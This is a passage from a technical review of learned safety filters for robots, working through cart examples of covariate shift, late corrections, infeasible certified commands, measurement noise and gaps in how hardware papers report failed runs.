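A filter can also fail by becoming less cautious. Suppose the first runs use a margin of 0.5 m/s and the drift is −0.1 m/s, so the cart stops 40 cm short of the line. The network learns the drift correctly everywhere the cart has been. The engineer then removes the margin, and the cart enters the last 40 cm for the first time. If the floor is steeper there and the drift is −0.4 m/s, the cart ends up 30 cm past the line.

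Taylor and colleagues list this mismatch between training data and later use, called covariate shift, among the practical limits on learning. The clearest possible example on hardware is the Crazyflie that began learning before it had been exposed to the strongest wind, though this is unconfirmed.

Refitting the model after each run adds the missing states to the training data only after the robot has visited them. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues propose, as future work, a controller that keeps the robot close to states it has already visited.

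### Corrections that arrive late

Even a network that can represent the wind perfectly may learn about it too late. Suppose the cart is 5 cm from the line, approaching as fast as the filter allows, when a gust adds −0.6 m/s. With α = 1 per second and no correction, ḣ = −h − 0.6, so

h(t) = −0.6 + 0.65·e^(−t)

The cart crosses the line after 0.08 seconds. If a perfect correction arrives after half a second, h has already fallen to about −0.21 m. The filter then takes another three seconds to bring the cart back to within 1 cm of the line.

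The next table applies the same formula to the update times of the two Crazyflie systems. A quadrotor accelerates differently from the cart, so the distances only illustrate the scale of the problem.

| Delay | Process that takes this long | Cart's h when the correction arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | One step of the filter | 4.4 cm |
| 0.1 s | One update of the error bound in *Neural Barriers* | −1.2 cm |
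| 0.5 s | One new network in *Neural Barriers* | −21 cm |
| 1.33 s | Training one network for Pan and colleagues | −43 cm |

The real delay can be almost twice the training time. In *Neural Barriers*, data that arrive while one network is training are used to train the next one. If a gust begins just after training starts, the first network trained on data from the gust is ready nearly a second later, when the cart would be 36 cm past the line.

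An outdated correction can be worse than none. If the wind has been blowing the cart away from the line at 0.6 m/s and then reverses, the filter still corrects for the old wind. The error is now −1.2 m/s, and after half a second h is −0.44 m.

In general, if the robot starts at h₀ and the uncorrected error has size d, the time before it crosses is

t = (1/α)·ln(1 + α·h₀/d)

To withstand the −0.6 m/s gust for half a second, the cart would have to be 39 cm from the line when the gust began. A delay therefore requires a distance margin, which depends on the strongest wind the designer expects.

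Among failures in the learning itself, late correction has the best hardware evidence, from the Crazyflie's start-up violations beside the tower fan. Training the model beforehand avoids this delay only if the recorded wind resembles the wind in flight. According to *Neural Barriers*, a wind-adaptive flight controller called Neural-Fly needs about 12 minutes of flight data from varied winds.

### No certified command

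When the effect of the commands is known and the motors are strong enough, a filter can always find a command that satisfies a single barrier condition. There may be no such command if the margin grows with the command, as it does in the filter by Dhiman and colleagues.

For one command with independent errors, the filter needs a u that satisfies

v + w·u − k·√(σ_b² + σ_a²·u²) ≥ 0

Here v is the predicted ḣ at zero command plus α·h, and w is the estimated effect of one unit of command on ḣ. The standard deviations of these two predictions are σ_b and σ_a, and k is the multiplier. A command that satisfies this inequality is certified, meaning it meets the barrier condition for every error within the band.

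If |w| is greater than k·σ_a, a strong enough command always works. If it is smaller, a certified command exists only when

v ≥ σ_b·√(k² − w²/σ_a²)

Suppose the cart's motor has an estimated effect of w = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and k = 2. A command of 1 m/s away from the wall might then move the cart 0.2 m/s towards it. With a learned drift of −0.25 m/s, a σ_b of 0.1 m/s and α = 1 per second, the filter can certify some commands until the cart is 36 cm from the line. Any closer, it can't certify any command, so the program has no solution near the boundary, where the filter matters most.

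Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, derive the conditions for any number of commands. In the general case, w is a vector of estimated effects and Σ_a is their covariance matrix. A certified command exists if the smallest eigenvalue of

k²·Σ_a − w·wᵀ

is negative, which means that some combination of commands has an estimated effect larger than k standard deviations. Software can check this before solving the program. If the eigenvalue isn't negative, a certified command may still exist, as it did for the cart when it was far from the line.

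The eigenvalue test assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large. If more data reduced the uncertainty about the cart's motor from 0.6 to 0.3, the cart would pass the test everywhere, but it would need a command of 0.73 m/s at the line. If the motor were limited to 0.5 m/s, the program would still have no solution there.

Castañeda and colleagues simulated a car that had to keep a safe distance from a slower one. The following car's true mass was 3,300 kg, twice the value in the nominal model. After a first run with the nominal filter, each learning run stopped as soon as the filter's optimization program had no solution, which was always before the car got too close. By the seventh run, with 189 data points in total, the program had a solution throughout. Stopping early kept the simulated car safe, but a real car would keep moving after the program failed and would still need some command.

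### Gathering the missing data in time

*Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm meant to prevent the problem. When the car is far from the one in front, the controller mostly tracks the desired speed, so the data may contain little information about braking. The algorithm monitors the eigenvalue above. When the eigenvalue rises almost to zero, the car applies a command in the direction currently estimated to be safest, records the response and refits the model. The car therefore brakes occasionally on an open road to collect data on how its brakes work.

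In simulation, the method with test commands kept the car safe without prior data. Without the test commands, and with data collected only at regular intervals, the filter's optimization problem became unsolvable as the car approached the one in front, and the car violated its safety limit. The filter needed no test commands when it had suitable data recorded beforehand.

The method needs at least one reliable safe direction to start with. It also requires the command to appear directly in ḣ, which rules out position limits on robots whose commands produce accelerations. The car met the second requirement because its safe distance depended on its speed.

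*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where no certified command exists. As long as there is a certified command, the filter uses the pessimistic end of the error band, as usual. When there isn't, it switches to the optimistic end and applies the command that would raise h fastest if the model's errors were all favourable. It then measures the result, updates the Gaussian process and checks again for a certified command. If the command it tried worked less well than predicted, the new data make the filter less likely to choose it again.

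Each wrong guess uses up some of the distance to the boundary. If the cart can move at 1 m/s and needs ten trials, it loses at most 10 cm at 100 trials a second, but up to a metre at ten a second. By the same reasoning, the safety theorem requires known limits on how fast the state can change and on the unknown function's norm, as well as sampling fast enough to finish exploring before the robot reaches the boundary. The printed inequality for the sampling time is reversed, which implies that slower sampling is safer, but the explanation below it makes the intended direction clear.

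The theorem also assumes that at every state some command satisfies the barrier condition with a margin of ε. An earlier version, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), explains how to obtain this margin by enlarging the safe set. With ε = 0.1 m/s and α = 1 per second, the cart could go 10 cm past the original line, so the designer must place the line where this does no serious harm.

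In the 2025 simulations by Capone and colleagues, a car regained a certified command after about six seconds and a quadrotor after about two, both sampling 100,000 times a second. The team also ran 100 simulations at each of several lower rates. At low rates their method sometimes failed, though less often than random exploration. The quadrotor was also unusually powerful. Its thrust, defined as an acceleration, could reach 15,000, which would be about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is m/s².

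Neither approach has been tested on a robot. Khan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier studies of learned barriers, including one that used a Gaussian process and a cone program, had been done only in simulation. The 2022 and 2025 exploration papers also leave more complex or real systems to future work.

Most of the filters that ran on robots, including those on AMBER-3M and the Crazyflie, avoided this kind of failure by leaving uncertainty about the command's effect out of their constraints. This made their optimization problems easier to solve, but the filters could not detect when a command's effect was poorly known.

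### Noise in the training data

Many of these methods learn from a measured ḣ, which the software obtains by subtracting successive values of h and dividing by the time step T. If each value has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the result has noise with standard deviation √2·σ/T. For 1 mm of noise and 120 readings a second, that is 0.17 m/s, more than half of the cart's original 0.3 m/s drift. A barrier on position may require an acceleration, which takes a second subtraction and has noise of √6·σ/T², or 35 m/s².

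Faster sampling shortens the learning delay but increases the noise in velocities calculated from positions. At the 100,000 samples a second in the simulations by Capone and colleagues, 1 mm of position noise would become 141 m/s of velocity noise. Their theory assumes direct measurements of the rate of change, with noise that does not grow as the sampling interval shrinks. Some sensors, such as gyroscopes, measure rates directly, but a robot that calculates its velocity from positions would not meet this assumption.

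Smoothing reduces the noise but adds delay. If the software compares readings a tenth of a second apart, the noise falls to 0.014 m/s. But the result applies to the middle of that interval, so it is already 0.05 seconds old. In the gust example, the cart took only 0.08 seconds to cross the line.

When training takes place between runs, the software can correct for the delay from smoothing by aligning the data with the correct times. But smoothing still flattens short peaks. An error of −0.6 m/s that lasts 0.02 seconds appears as −0.12 m/s in a 0.1-second average. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues smoothed h before differentiating it, and trained on the mean absolute error because outliers affect it less. This is sensible if the outliers are noise, but a brief, real error can look the same, and the depth of a violation may depend on it.

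The networks in *Neural Barriers* learn from recorded states instead of differentiated labels, but noise still affects their training. At 120 readings a second, a drift error of 0.17 m/s shifts the position predicted one step ahead by only 1.4 mm, the same as the noise in the difference between two readings. Predicting over a longer interval would make a steady drift easier to detect but blur any change within that interval. No hardware experiment discussed here isolates noisy differentiation as the cause of a violation.

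### Violations as training data

In several methods, the first violations are part of the procedure. Taylor and colleagues started learning on the Segway with the uncorrected filter, and Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues did the same on AMBER-3M. In the 2021 car simulation by Castañeda and colleagues, the first run continued until the car violated its limit.

Introducing the learned filter gradually can prolong this stage. Suppose the cart stops at −0.30 m with its nominal filter and at −0.05 m with its learned filter. If the trust weight rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 over five episodes, the cart stops at −0.30, −0.24, −0.18, −0.11 and −0.05 m. It crosses the line every time, even if the network was as good after the first episode as after the last.

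A crude margin would avoid this. If the engineer knows only that the drift is no worse than −0.3 m/s, a margin of 0.3 m/s stops the cart at the line, and the engineer can still learn the drift from the log. Some hardware teams collected data in similarly safe ways. The G1 humanoid walked without obstacles, and one of the pretrained Crazyflie networks was trained on flights under a robust filter.

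Whether a violation during training matters depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. The Segway could exceed its mild pitch-rate limit without falling, while a biped that misses a stepping stone has much less room for error.

### Missing information about failed runs

The hardware papers give far less detail about failures than about final results. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues do not state whether the real AMBER-3M fell under the nominal filter, and they mention neither discarded runs nor a safety tether. The robot walks in a vertical plane, so something must keep it from falling sideways, but they do not describe that support or say whether it could also catch a forward fall.

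The 2019 Segway paper does not mention aborted runs, falls or a tether, and the 2020 letter does not give the number of hardware training episodes, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate for the learning period from either paper. These omissions are not evidence that anyone hid failures, since both papers are short and there may have been nothing to report.

Another gap is that the two Segway papers do not report whether the solver ever failed. A controller may respond to an unsolvable program by repeating its last command or relaxing the constraint, and neither would be obvious from a plot of h. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues state that they encountered no unsolvable programs.

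The simulation papers report failures more openly. Castañeda and colleagues (2021) explain why each early run stopped, and Capone and colleagues plot how often their own method fails. A hardware paper could do the same by listing every run started, the reason for each early stop and any intervention by a person or tether. A tether can affect the learning as well as the safety record. If it carries part of the robot's weight, the network learns the motion of a supported robot, and its correction may be wrong once the tether comes off.
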